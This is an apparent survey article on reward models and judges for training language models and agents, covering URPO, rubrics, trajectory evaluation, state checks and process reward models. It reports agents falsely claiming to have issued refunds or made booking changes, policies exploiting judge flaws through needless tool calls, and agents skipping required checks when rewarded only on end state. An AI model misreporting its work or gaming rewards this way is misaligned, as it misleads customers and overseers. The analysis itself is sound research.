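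The judge is also untested on longer responses. During training, the researchers turned off the policy's extended reasoning and capped responses at 4,096 tokens so that the judge could read them whole. Frontier models write far more than that on hard problems. A new policy may need a new judge, since judges trained on other models' responses improved this policy less.

### One model as player and referee

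In RLLM the judge's weights stay fixed while the policy improves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese chip company Moore Threads argue in *URPO* that a fixed judge eventually limits a policy that keeps improving. They use one model as both policy and judge and train it in a single GRPO loop.

Each batch in that loop mixes three kinds of data. For mathematics and code, the model answers and rules check the result. For preference data, the model reads several responses that already have a known ranking and gives each a score, and its reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

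reward = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the known ranking is A, then B, then C, and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It orders two of the three pairs correctly (A above B and A above C) and one incorrectly (C above B), so the reward is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses and scores them together in one prompt, and those scores become the rewards. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model has some practice at scoring before its own scores are used as rewards.

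Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO using a separate generative judge. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval against GRPO's 42.2, and averaged 35.7 on mathematics against 32.7. On a newer base model, Qwen3-8B, it led in instruction following (39.3 against 36.8) but not in mathematics (39.6 against 39.8). Training collapsed with the standard Llama-3.1-8B, so they had to switch to a version with extra training on reasoning.

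The paper also reports that the model was better at judging than the separate judge, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better response. However, the 85.2 belongs to a version trained without open-ended instructions. That version scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, so different models were best at judging and at answering.

In URPO, practice at solving checkable problems did little to teach the model how to judge other work. Without preference data, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, barely above the base model's 57.2, even though it had trained on mathematics, code and its own verdicts. Without mathematics and code, it still scored 84.7. These results give only weak support to the idea that judging skill carries over from one field to another. A shared judge would probably still need human preferences, or something equivalent, for open-ended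 tasks.

URPO also keeps exact, rule-based checks for mathematics and code throughout, and the model scores only what the rules cannot. It merges the policy with the reward model for open-ended tasks, but keeps the division between rule-based and model-based rewards that DeepSeek used for R1.

### Why one number may not be enough

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, object that RLLM and URPO both give each response a single score. In their view, a policy trained against such a score for long enough will optimize whichever dimension of quality, such as accuracy, safety or style, raises the score most.

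A single score also cannot represent preferences that go round in a circle. Take three responses to the same question, ranked on three qualities:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A reader compares responses A, B and C on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever of two responses wins on more of these qualities. The reader chooses A over B for accuracy and brevity, B over C for accuracy and warmth, and C over A for brevity and warmth. Each choice is reasonable, but no reward function r can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices must misrank at least one pair or give all three responses the same score.

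The General Preference Model, which Umer and colleagues take from earlier work, gives each response a position on one or more planes instead of a point on a line. On a single plane, with response i at (aᵢ, bᵢ), the margin by which i beats j is

s(i, j) = bᵢ · aⱼ − aᵢ · bⱼ

If the responses lie on a circle of radius 1, this equals the sine of the angle from j to i. With C at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°, A beats B by sin 120°, or about 0.87, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The logistic formula used in Bradley–Terry converts this margin to a win probability of about 70%. The full model uses several planes (three in the main experiments) and sums their margins with weights that depend on the prompt.

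To train a policy, Umer and colleagues average each response's margins against the rest of its group, separately for each plane. They normalise each plane's averages as GRPO normalises rewards, then add the planes together. In the example above, every response has one win and one equal loss, so all the averages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the circle. That seems right, since there is no best response to learn from. The practical benefit of normalising separately is that a plane that tracks length, say, cannot dominate the total just because its numbers are larger. If a monitor detects that the differences between responses are concentrating on one plane, it reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

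Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, trained on the same preferences, reached 41.9%. With only one plane, the new method reached 44.2%, so most of the gain depends on the extra dimensions. Part of the 14.6-point lead comes from the length correction, because the new policy wrote shorter responses. Without the correction, it led by 7.8 points. Umer and colleagues used one starting model and one set of preferences, with GPT-4 Turbo as the automatic judge.

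None of this is evidence against using one model for everything. A generative judge could write separate scores for accuracy and warmth, and trainers could normalise each one separately. But a final answer in mathematics needs only one score. If Umer and colleagues are right, a shared judge needs to give separate scores for open-ended work, and the training algorithm has to treat those differently from a single score.

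### Rubrics as a common format

A written rubric, which lists the criteria for one prompt, is a simpler way to score several dimensions separately. A judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). A rubric can mix criteria that a program could check with criteria that need judgement, so the same format works for a calculation, an essay or a task that involves both.

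Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a 25-year loan of €200,000 at 4% interest, with an explanation for someone who has never borrowed money. A rubric might look like this, with the verdicts on one response in the last column:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a monthly payment of about €1,056 | 5 | Met |
| States that the figure assumes a fixed rate | 2 | Met |
| Explains why early payments are mostly interest | 2 | Not met |
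| Uses no unexplained financial terms | 1 | Met |

The response earns 8 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.8. Anyone can see why it got that score and change the rubric if the reason looks wrong, which is much harder with a scalar reward model.

The choice of points implicitly determines how much reward a wrong answer can earn. Suppose the policy makes two attempts, both with the wrong payment. One meets every other criterion and earns 0.5, while the other also omits the explanation of interest and earns 0.3. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so the policy learns to produce the wrong answer that includes the explanation. The developer can prevent this by giving no reward unless the payment is right, but then the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is wrong.

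Rubrics also shift the difficulty to whoever writes them. The writer of a complete rubric for a large program would have to anticipate every unusual input and decide how much each one matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* adds that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge that applies them. The RLLM researchers treat written rubrics as a special case of their own method, since a reasoning judge can work out suitable criteria itself. Letting the judge do this saves labour but gives up the main advantage of a rubric, that people can read and correct the criteria before training starts.

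Rewards in a common format can also come from different evaluators. A program could check the loan payment while a language model assessed the explanation, and the reward would still be a single number.

### Judging work that has no right answer

The hardest case for a shared judge is work with no reference answer and no agreed criteria. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with AI safety research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 using a rubric. Their initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only the verdicts they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a researcher would agree with the label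 on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. On the more ordinary requests used for InstructGPT, the reward model agreed with labellers almost as often as they agreed with one another, with a gap of no more than three points.

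Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same prompt. That is a tiny sample, but it matters for training because GRPO relies on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt and too little to whether it was good research.

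The test may underrate both the researchers and the model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might help, but newer models have not done better so far. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. Models with similar abilities have solved famous problems in mathematics, so producing checkable work well evidently does not guarantee good judgement of research plans.

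Models may also be biased towards their own work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias might do less harm than expected in GRPO, because every response in a group comes from the same policy. If a judge adds half a point to everything that policy writes, subtracting the group's average removes it. The bias is more dangerous if the judge favours the responses most typical of its own style, because the bias then differs within the group and training strengthens it. URPO is especially exposed to this because the same model writes and judges the responses, and only the preference data in each batch pull its judgments back towards an outside standard.

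## Can a reward model tell whether an agent has completed its task?

Unlike a research proposal, an agent's task often has a definite outcome, such as whether a customer received a refund. But the evaluator may not see that outcome. It reads a trajectory, in which the agent's own messages are only part of the evidence and sometimes contradict the rest.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund €80 for a pair of headphones. The attempt might go like this:

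| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | Headphones, €80, eligible for a refund |
| The agent requests the refund | The tool returns an error because the customer's card has expired |
| The agent closes the support ticket | The ticket's status changes to "solved" |
| The agent writes to the customer | The message states that €80 is on its way |
| The conversation ends | The shop's database contains no refund |

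An agent can make an error partway through a task and still end with a polite, seemingly complete answer. A reward model that reads only the final message can miss the error. It can find the error if it reads the whole trajectory, but it has to connect that step with a message that may come dozens of steps later.

Suppose the refund tool had returned "request accepted", but the bank had rejected the payment a minute later. Every step in the trajectory would look right, and the failure would appear only in the shop's payment records. Or the agent might issue the refund but also cancel another of the customer's orders by mistake. An evaluator that checks only for the refund would miss the cancellation. These problems don't arise in mathematics, because everything a verifier has to check is in the answer.

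An agent can report a change it hasn't made. Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, a post from Microsoft, describe an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, although the booking's special requests field was still empty.

### Choosing the better of two attempts

A single tool call is the simplest thing to judge. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FC-RewardBench, whose 1,500 items each contain a user's request, a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect call that a model actually made. In 650 of them the mistake is a wrong value, such as a player count of 5 instead of 6. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences gave inconsistent results. Six large language models used as judges all scored above 80%, but a scalar reward model that Agarwal and colleagues trained on 180,000 examples of tool use did best, with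 only 14 billion parameters. Best-of-N selection with their models improved agents' results by up to 25% on average. An unrelated paper with the same name, *ToolRM* (2025), made the test harder by using longer conversations and mistakes from seven leading models.

A correct call is still only one step of a task. Plan-RewardBench, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, contains 1,171 pairs of complete trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The tasks belong to four families:

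- **Complex planning (484 pairs).** The agent has to divide a request into parts and respect constraints, which the user may change midway.
- **Error recovery (361 pairs).** A tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to work out why and try something different.
- **Irrelevant or unavailable tools (275 pairs).** The agent should answer directly or admit that it cannot help, without inventing a result.
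- **Safety refusal (51 pairs).** The agent should refuse a harmful request promptly but not refuse harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues wanted the worse trajectory in each pair to look plausible. About 70% of the trajectories came from various models attempting the tasks and making natural mistakes. For another 8%, a program inserted a specific fault, such as a forgotten budget limit or a failed call repeated without changes. The remaining 22% were mostly near misses, made by having a language model worsen one thing in the agent's messages in a high-scoring trajectory without changing the tool calls or their results. Wang and colleagues also matched the trajectories in each pair for length, so that an evaluator could not succeed by preferring the longer one. The match is poor for safety refusal, where the rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the preferred ones 1,219.

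A panel of language models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5 using a rubric for its family. Under the planning rubric, an agent gets the lowest score if it attributes a fact to a tool whose results do not contain it, as the support agent did in its message about the refund. Wang and colleagues kept a pair of trajectories only if a second, direct comparison gave the same preference as the scores.

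Two people then judged 291 of the pairs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety refusal. People can therefore tell the trajectories apart fairly reliably. But these kappas compare the two people with each other, not with the language models' labels.

The evaluators were much less accurate than one might expect from this agreement. The table gives the accuracy of the best scalar reward model, the best specialised generative reward model and the best general-purpose judge, with GPT-5 for comparison. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

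| Evaluator | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Irrelevant tools | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 |
| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | 66.5 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-Plus (general judge) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 (general judge) | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 |

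The averages hardly differ, so a written assessment gave no clear advantage over a single number. Scores on individual types of task differ much more. GPT-5 was the best of all 21 evaluators at safety refusal but worse than chance at hard planning. This is a problem for a shared reward model, because an average of about 70% can hide a type of task on which the evaluator is useless. The safety and hard planning scores are rough, since they are based on only 51 and 73 pairs.

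Accuracy held up for inputs of less than about 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Judges that compare two trajectories lost the most accuracy, probably because they have to read both. But judges did better than scalar models on trajectories with more than 30 turns, averaging 65.8% against 52.0%. Scalar models therefore seem to handle long text better than long chains of events.

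Some of the errors would be easy for a policy to exploit. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that just answered the question. They also gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything, so a policy trained on their verdicts would learn to make useless calls. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges rewarded the agent for completing the original plan.

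An evaluator with these faults can still help choose among an agent's attempts. Wang and colleagues took four attempts by one agent at each task in a separate benchmark of tool use. Choosing at random gave a score of 49.3, and a perfect choice would have given 61.5. Choosing with Qwen-Plus gave 55.1, almost half of the possible gain.

### Websites and desktop software

Plan-RewardBench's evaluators only choose between two attempts, but training often requires a verdict on a single attempt. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges of web agents on such verdicts. Four models attempted 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, including shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts labelled the 1,302 trajectories for success, side effects and repetitive loops. A second expert labelled some of the trajectories and agreed with the first about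 success in 89.3% of cases.

Lù and colleagues then compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rules. When the rules accepted an attempt, the experts usually agreed, but the rules rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. A rule written for one expected route or answer will miss others, such as when an agent asked to make an offer on a certain phone finds a different listing that suits the request equally well. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, missed far fewer successes, but three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed.

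*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) contains 272 trajectories from seven agents working in ten categories of desktop software, including browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. People labelled 139 trajectories as successes and 133 as failures, counting harmful side effects as failure. They also labelled 346 individual steps. The reward models were vision-language models that were given a sequence of screenshots.

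| Evaluator | Setting | Accepted attempts that had succeeded (precision) | Successful attempts accepted (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | Web | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | Web | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | Desktop | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | Desktop | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| Unanimous vote of three | Desktop | 89.8% | 56.8% |

Precision depends on the share of attempts that succeed, so the web and desktop rows are not directly comparable. Within the desktop rows, changing only the prompt reduced the share of failed attempts that GLM-4.5V accepted from 29% to 17%. The unanimous vote combines GLM-4.5V under both prompts with a smaller model, and gives no verdict unless all three agree. The published rates imply that it accepted about 7% of failed attempts and gave no verdict on about a third of the trajectories. Lin and colleagues argue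 that the lower error rate is worth the missing verdicts, because a trainer can generate more attempts but cannot easily undo the effects of wrong rewards. They have not tested this in training. If the vote abstains mostly on unusual solutions, the policy will rarely receive a reward for them.

Specialised training did not guarantee a better evaluator. SE-WSM, a reward model for desktop agents, was trained on 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. Its accuracy was 54.8%, lower than the 59.6% of the general model it was built on. The tool-call reward model from Agarwal and colleagues succeeded, but it had far more training data and a much narrower task. A specialised reward model seems to need broad examples even within its own field.

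Lin and colleagues examined 53 errors GLM-4.5V made as a judge. In about 36%, it read the screenshots correctly but reasoned badly from them. In another 30%, it misread the screenshots, for example by overlooking that an agent had failed to strike through the last few characters of a line. Better models should make fewer of both errors. But a better model would not help in another case, where an agent had to compress an image to less than 600 kilobytes, because no screenshot showed the file's size. A script could have read the size from the disk.

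### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

The most direct comparison between judges and exact checks uses tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with a target state. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two OpenAI models attempt 90 tasks repeatedly, for 2,160 episodes in all. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini read each episode's transcript twice.

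The judge reached the same verdict on both readings in 98.2% of cases, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own (native) scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 98.5% of the episodes that native scoring passed, but also 92.3% of those that native scoring failed, so a policy trained with its verdicts as the reward would learn very little. If half of a group of eight attempts had failed, and the judge's errors were independent, it would pass all eight about two times in three, making every GRPO advantage in the group zero.

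Native scoring makes mistakes too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that was not eligible. The conversations ended pleasantly, and the judge passed all 11. It passed 10 when given the complete transcript instead of a shortened one. With the policy document added, it passed all 11 again.

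Im compared the judges with a minimal rule that uses no model. The rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred, and passes the episode if the two match.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
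| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Minimal rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The rule caught every forbidden change, but Im's definition guaranteed this result. Im counted a change as forbidden if people judged it wrong and the benchmark expected no change, and the rule detects any change where none is expected. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them. Most of the others involved a change that the task called for but the agent got wrong, such as changing the wrong item, which the rule cannot detect.

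GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of the same 53 without the policy document, so a strong judge can find errors that the rule misses. But its overall agreement with people was no better than the rule's, because it also marked 11 of the 55 correct episodes as failures. The policy document made it stricter but no more accurate. A reward that marks 40 of 55 correct episodes as failures would discourage the agent being trained from completing its tasks correctly.

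The study is limited in that it used a single vendor's judges, two domains, and annotators from the same company. But the judges' weakness on tasks of this kind is too large to be due to sampling chance.

### Training on the records themselves

If a judge reads the records so badly, a developer can skip the judge and compute the reward from the records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Microsoft's ThinkingBox for this purpose. It runs an agent against a simulated customer and a private copy of a company's database, then applies a set of checks that each return 1 or 0. The reward is their product:

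reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

In the headphones example, the checks might be that an €80 refund exists, that no other order has changed, and that the final message matches the records. The agent that only claimed to have issued the refund fails the first and third, so its reward is 0 × 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that issued the refund but cancelled another order would also get 0. Any sequence of actions that reaches the right end state earns the reward, which avoids one weakness of the rules in web benchmarks.

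ThinkingBox's benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting support. Li and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on the outcome of such checks, using tasks outside the benchmark. The model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, compared with 58.31% for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the improvement was probably in consistency. Before training, the model solved 453 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but it solved only 38 every time. After training, it solved 107 every time. In one example from Kundu and Milletari, a traveller wants a different hotel room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model in none. A judge like the one in Im's study might well have rewarded the untrained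 model, because it issued a refund, closed the ticket and told the traveller that everything was done.

This is good evidence that exact state checks work as a training reward, but weaker evidence that the agent has improved in general, because the benchmark grades agents with the same kind of check used to train them. Only 30 of the 507 tasks check the agent's final message. In the rest, an agent could leave the database in the right state, mislead the customer about it and still pass.

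### When nobody knows the right final state

The usual objection to state checks is that most real tasks have no target state to compare with. Im notes that companies rely on judges for this reason. ThinkingBox's designers had to write a starting database, a simulated customer and a set of checks for each task, and they removed tasks with ambiguous goals or unverifiable outcomes. The benchmark therefore covers the work best suited to exact checks. No such check exists for a request to find a reliable supplier or plan an enjoyable holiday.

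This objection is weaker for training than for monitoring a live service. A developer can build a simulated airline in which every task has a known answer, train an agent there, and hope that the skill carries over to real airlines. But the developer has to build more simulations as the tasks become more varied.

For live services, Im suggests an option that takes less work: specifying for each type of request whether the agent should change anything. That works for a question about opening hours. It would not have caught the forbidden cancellation, because whether an airline should cancel a booking depends on the fare, the timing and the reason as well as the type of request. Someone has to turn those conditions into checks, or a model has to assess them.

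State checks can also reward the wrong behaviour. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the same airline tasks, in which 8–17% of the agents' changes to the database violated policy even though the final state was correct. For example, an agent might skip an identity check for a customer who happens to be genuine. If its reward is based on the end state, it would learn that the check is unnecessary.

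A learned judge is therefore useful if it is given the right evidence, starting with complete tool results. In Im's experiments, some agents had a safeguard in which a model reviewed each change before it took effect. In one episode the safeguard rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the tool's result, but the reviewing model received only the first 800 characters, so better reasoning could not have produced the right verdict.

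Full transcripts are not enough, as shown by the judge that passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. In ThinkingBox, on average about 80% of failures involved a tool error or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover, and these leave traces in the transcript. In another 10%, the agent changed the records without causing a tool error but left them in the wrong state. To catch those failures, a judge needs a list of what changed in the database, including records that nobody asked the agent to touch. The list also makes side effects much easier to find, which judges do poorly without it. In AgentRewardBench, more than nine in ten of the side effects that a GPT-4o mini judge reported were false alarms.

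Such a list requires no target state. A company can record every change that an agent makes, and the judge only has to decide whether those changes suit the request, much as a learned verifier compares an answer with a reference. For desktop software, the judge could receive file sizes, settings and saved documents alongside the screenshots. Lin and colleagues found that marking where the agent clicked also helps, because judges often inferred the wrong action from two successive screenshots. But in one of Lù and colleagues' comparisons, a judge that received both a screenshot and a text description of the final page was slightly less precise than one that received only the screenshot.

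The judge also needs the relevant rules in a usable form. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a whole policy document made it reject most of the correct episodes. Im proposes breaking the policy into conditions that a program or model can check against individual events, such as whether the agent confirmed the fare class before cancelling. As with a rubric, a program could check some conditions exactly and the judge could check the rest.

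Some of those remaining conditions will be hard for any evaluator to judge. When Im and a colleague read the same policies and transcripts to decide whether the agent had complied, they at first agreed on only 65% of episodes. Their agreement rose to 74% after they decided to consider only the final state. None of the four evaluators Im compared on this question did better than a rule that labels every episode compliant.

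## Can one model reward the individual steps of a long task?

Even a perfect check of whether an agent completed its task does not show which of its actions deserve credit. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, one task is to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Suppose a policy attempts this task four times and succeeds only the first time.

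| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the same drawer three times, finds a cup, heats it, puts it in the cabinet | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Finds a cup, heats it, leaves it on the counter | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Finds a cup, puts it in the cabinet cold | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Walks between two shelves until time runs out | 0 | −0.58 |

The update encourages the repeated searches in attempt 1 as strongly as the heating, and discourages the heating in attempt 2 as strongly as the wandering in attempt 4. Over many groups these errors partly cancel, because heating occurs in successful attempts more often than wandering does. But this takes many attempts, and longer tasks need more. Dividing credit for an outcome among the steps that led to it is called credit assignment, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, treats it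 as the field's central technical problem.

If attempt 1 had failed too, every advantage would be zero, even though two of the other attempts got partway. Early in training, all the attempts at a task usually fail. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on groups of eight attempts per task. In the first iteration, all eight failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

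### Step labels in mathematics

Process reward models began as a way to find mistakes in mathematical solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. The OpenAI team trained a model to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would give a score of about 0.16. The highest-scoring of many solutions was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results. The team used the scores only to select solutions, not to train a policy.

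Human labels of this kind are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. A model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as good if at least one completion reached the known answer. A softer version scored the step by the share of completions that reached it. Reinforcement learning with these step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward model scored only the whole solution.

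The labels were noisier than they appeared. If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step usually gets a good label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared sources of labels on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. Training on 860,000 sampled labels gave a score of 40.1, training on a language model's labels for the same solutions gave 46.5, and training on 264,000 human-labelled examples gave 56.5. They attribute the sampled labels' lower score to completions measuring how likely a step is to lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct.

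DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct.

Language models that reason about a step before judging it have since replaced scalar step models. *StepWiser* (2025) trains such a judge by reinforcement learning, with labels that still come from completions. Often the judge needs no special training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, well above every trained step model compared in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Labels can also come from a proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into the formal language Lean and marks the step wrong if Lean rejects it. However, a faulty translation can cause a sound step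 to be marked wrong. This happened in one example because the Lean version named a library theorem in a form that the checker did not accept.

### Finding the wrong step

Strong results on ProcessBench did not carry over to harder mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,860 steps in proofs that three leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step model from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weakest models marked nearly every step as correct.

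Both benchmarks score a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on sound work and its accuracy on flawed work, so a model that accepts too much flawed work gets a low score. A judge that accepts 95% of sound proofs but finds the error in only 32% of flawed ones scores about 48.

Kong, Wu and colleagues' *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which includes 888 university-level proofs, found the same weakness in newer models. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but its explanation of the error matched the experts' in only 55%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, 65.1. Skill at writing proofs did not reliably predict skill at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of 11 models at writing undergraduate proofs but ninth at checking. A newer model's skill at writing proofs is therefore weak evidence that it can supply reliable step rewards.

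In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 72% of olympiad proofs correctly, including the position of any error. This rose to 81% when it also received the results of formal checks.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench ignores a missing justification unless it affects whether the solution is valid. Kong and colleagues label every error in a proof and separate the fatal ones from those a small correction would fix, because the first error is often not fatal. A shared step judge would need one convention, or an instruction about which to apply.

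The best evidence that step judgement transfers from mathematics to agents comes from GPRM, which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained on mathematical solutions. When judging a step, GPRM reads the whole attempt, including later steps, and its own verdicts on earlier ones. Without further training, the 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest error in 54% of failed agent attempts from ALFWorld, WebShop and a test of general assistants. GPT-4.1 found it in 28% with a simple prompt and 45% inside a system built for debugging agents. These results show transfer, although GPT-4.1 is an old model and GPRM failed to find the earliest error in 46% of attempts. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues did not use the verdicts to train an agent.

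### A question about every step

Fan and colleagues did train agents on step verdicts, with a method called DM-PRM. Its evaluator is Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with probabilities and writes no text. After each attempt, Jev receives the task, a log of the agent's actions and their results, and a note of whether the attempt succeeded. For every step it answers one question: did this step make progress towards completing the task? The trainer standardises the answers and adds them to the usual advantage:

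credit = (p − mean p in the group) / max(standard deviation of p in the group, 0.1)

advantage of the step = GRPO advantage + w × credit

Here p is the probability of "yes" and w is a weight. Suppose all four attempts at the cup task fail, and p has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 over all their steps. If heating the cup has p = 0.6, its credit is +2, while a return to an empty shelf with p = 0.1 gets −0.5. GRPO alone got no training signal from this group, but the step credits now favour heating the cup.

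The table shows success rates for the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, after training. GiGPO, an existing method, needs no judge because it compares actions that different attempts took from exactly the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
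| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

The gains over GRPO are large (24, 29 and 13 points), but GiGPO achieves most of the ALFWorld improvement and about half of the WebShop improvement using outcomes alone. The WebShop figures are also less convincing because most of the test goals appear in training. On goals the agents had not seen, the gain was 7.8 points (69.2% to 77.0%), based on one run of each method.

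Jev used the same weights in both environments, so it is a shared reward model in a limited sense. However, each environment has its own question text, which contains a good deal of advice. In ALFWorld, opening a place counts as progress only if the agent has not already searched it and it could hold a needed object. In WebShop, searching repeatedly without opening a product does not count as progress. Fan and colleagues chose the WebShop wording from four candidates after pilot runs with an earlier version.

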